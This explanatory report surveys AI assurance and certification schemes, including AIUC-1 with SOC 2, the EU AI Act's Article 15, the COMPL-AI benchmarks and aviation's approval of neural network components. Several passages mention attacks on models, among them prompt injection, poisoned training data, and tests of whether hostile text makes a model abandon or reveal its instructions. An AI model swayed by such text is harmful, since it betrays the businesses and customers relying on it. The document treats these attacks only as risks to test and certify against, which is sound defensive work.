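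In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in a scheme that the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established framework for reports on how service companies protect systems and data (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The combination makes sense because SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. The SOC 2 part may soon change, as the AICPA is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

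### An ethics mark and a national plan

IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* sets out a certification programme based on four ethical criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The criteria do not include accuracy or resistance to attack, though an assessor might consider both while examining bias or privacy. A transparent, well-documented system that often makes errors could presumably do well on these criteria.

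The British government has tried to expand the market for AI assurance without creating its own certificate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies that contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and predicted growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were reduced. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of this market. The roadmap included an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to draft a code of ethics for the profession, both of which concern the people who assess AI more than the systems they assess. The official website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the previous government. Meanwhile, private certifiers such as BSI have introduced their own schemes.

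### What EU law requires

The schemes above are mostly voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make an assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants, mark exams or judge whether people can repay a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. It adds some detail on each:

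- **Accuracy:** the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which measure.
- **Robustness:** the system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by means of a backup. If it keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future training data.
- **Cybersecurity:** the system must resist attempts to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, its protections must cover poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information.

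The article covers both reliability and security, but it doesn't specify a maximum error rate or how large a change a classifier must withstand. The appropriate levels depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own documentation and quality management, then sign a declaration. Providers of biometric systems can do this only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards recognised by the European Commission. Otherwise a notified body has to examine the system. That body can ask for more tests, inspect the training data and, if nothing else suffices, demand access to the model. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already exists for those products.

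Harmonised standards also matter to everyone else, because a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The Commission requested standards for the Act in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. Public comment on the first draft, which covers quality management, began only in October 2025. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI, partly to give the standards time to catch up. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

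Even finished standards are unlikely to prescribe a single error rate, since a tolerable rate for marking exams might be far too high for a medical device. They are more likely to set out how to choose a measure, test against it and report the result. The refund assistant would probably not be high-risk. Its owner's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

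### Turning the Act into tests

Before the standards were ready, researchers at the SRI Lab, LatticeFlow and INSAIT published COMPL-AI (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024), which they describe as the first technical interpretation of the EU AI Act. It comes with an open-source set of benchmarks for language models.

They started from the Act's broad principles, derived technical requirements from each, and looked for existing benchmarks to measure them. Under the principle of technical robustness and safety, for instance, a model should behave consistently and resist attack. They tested consistency by checking whether typos or rewording changed the model's answers and whether it contradicted itself, and tested resistance by checking whether hostile text could make it abandon or reveal its instructions.

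The researchers ran the benchmarks on 12 prominent models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They suggested that developers had focused on capabilities at the expense of these qualities. The models are now well out of date, so the gaps the researchers found in the tests may be more useful than the scores. They found no suitable benchmark for explainability or for people's ability to correct a model's behaviour. The available tests for copyright and privacy were too limited to show much. A test that looks for passages from a few known books cannot rule out that a model has memorised others.

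A good COMPL-AI score does not prove compliance. Like other benchmark averages, the scores carry no statistical guarantee, and no authority has declared which score is enough. Article 15 concerns a system built for a particular purpose, whereas these benchmarks test a language model largely on its own. LatticeFlow also has a commercial interest in the approach.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, give a more general explanation for the gaps. Traditional certification defines in advance a property and the procedure for checking it, and assumes that the system behaves the same way each time. But language models vary in their behaviour, and many of the properties people want from them have no precise definition or agreed measure. They propose to tie each certificate to a specific behaviour of an application and to collect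 evidence from the model's original training, its adaptation to the task and its use. They have tried this on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. Their scheme would clarify what a certificate covers, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### How aviation approves a learned component

Aviation regulators limit how often functions of the aircraft may fail, from one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to about one per 100,000 hours for failures classed as major. They do not ask for a failure rate for the software by itself, because no practical amount of testing could establish such a low rate.

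Aviation regulators classify software by the worst consequence of its failure. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the most critical software must meet 71 objectives, and the least critical software the standard regulates must meet 26. At the top level, developers must trace the code back to written requirements and show by testing that every condition in a decision can affect its outcome. Like a management audit, this relies mostly on evidence about process, here how people built and checked the software, but the evidence covers one particular program in great detail.

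Neural networks fit this system badly, since nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for additional evidence. The applicant must:

1. define the conditions in which the component will operate,
2. show that the training and test data represent those conditions,
3. provide a quantified bound on how well performance will carry over to new inputs,
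4. check that small changes to the input do not cause large changes in the output, and
5. verify the final version on the hardware that will run it.

The last step deals with the rounding differences that can invalidate a proof. Training also has to end before approval, so the component cannot keep learning in flight. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, but not ones that act without human oversight. EASA began to turn the guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025.

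Since 2011, a supplement to aviation's software standard, called DO-333, has allowed proofs to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Some testing on the real hardware remains compulsory. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a study of how such methods could support the approval of a neural network. The network and the properties to prove were similar to those Collins contributed to the verification competition. An applicant with such proofs, or with those for the ACAS Xu networks, would still need the evidence about data, hardware and operating conditions.

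### Do process audits help buyers or mislead them?

The certificates differ in how long they last as well as in what they cover.

| Scheme | Property | Evidence | Validity | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation manages AI systematically | Documents, records, interviews | Normally three years, with yearly checks | None |
| BSI, biometric systems | The product is ready for assessment under the AI Act | Documentation, quality system, sometimes model and data | None in law during the pilot; official certificates can last up to four years | None in the Act |
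| BSI, language-model applications | How well the finished application performs | Technical tests | No fixed term advertised | None advertised |
| BSI, risk management | The maker controls one product's risks | Assessment against two frameworks | No fixed term advertised | None advertised |
| AIUC-1 | The agent has safeguards, and outsiders have tested it | Controls audit and hostile tests | Yearly audit, tests every quarter | No maximum failure rate |
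| SOC 2 | A service company has suitable controls | An accountant's tests of the controls | Covers a date or period in the past | None |
| Aviation approval | The aircraft is safe with this component | Analysis, process evidence, tests, sometimes proofs | No expiry, but changes need approval | Yes for aircraft functions, none for software alone |

The best argument for process audits is that every other certificate depends on somebody noticing when it stops applying. If the refund assistant's provider replaces the model, last month's 1% limit no longer holds. A company with a working management process would find out and repeat the test, but without one it might go on quoting the old figure for a year. Many companies seem to lack such a process. In BSI's research, only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and 28% knew what data their AI tools relied on. BSI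 sells process audits, which is a reason for some caution about its figures, but they are plausible. Aviation's safety record also supports the use of process evidence, although aviation audits are much more demanding.

Critics object more to how buyers interpret certificates than to the audits themselves. In the survey that BSI cites, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Buyers cannot tell from a badge whether that organisation examined the tool, its maker or a set of written policies. Biometric Update warns that the services on the market are not interchangeable. AIUC also tells regulators that certification does not guarantee safety, and that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the product properly.

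The incentives are another concern. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps clients fix their shortcomings before it tests them. International rules forbid certifiers of management systems from consulting for the clients they certify.

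Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. That reason is strong only if the possible payouts are large compared with the income from certificates and policies, and it doesn't apply to harm that the insurance excludes. Older schemes have similar problems. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants warn the push for fast, high-volume SOC reports may reduce quality and objectivity.

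Both sides can be right, since an audit may improve a company's habits and still give its customers a false impression of the product. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A shop choosing a refund assistant should also ask how many times the testers tried to get an improper refund, how they chose those attempts, and how many succeeded.

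An auditor could go further and attest to a number, starting with the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires in the instructions for use. With the access described in the previous section, the auditor could check how the provider drew its test cases, re-mark some of the answers and confirm the calculation. Buyers would then have independent attestation of a claim about the system's behaviour.
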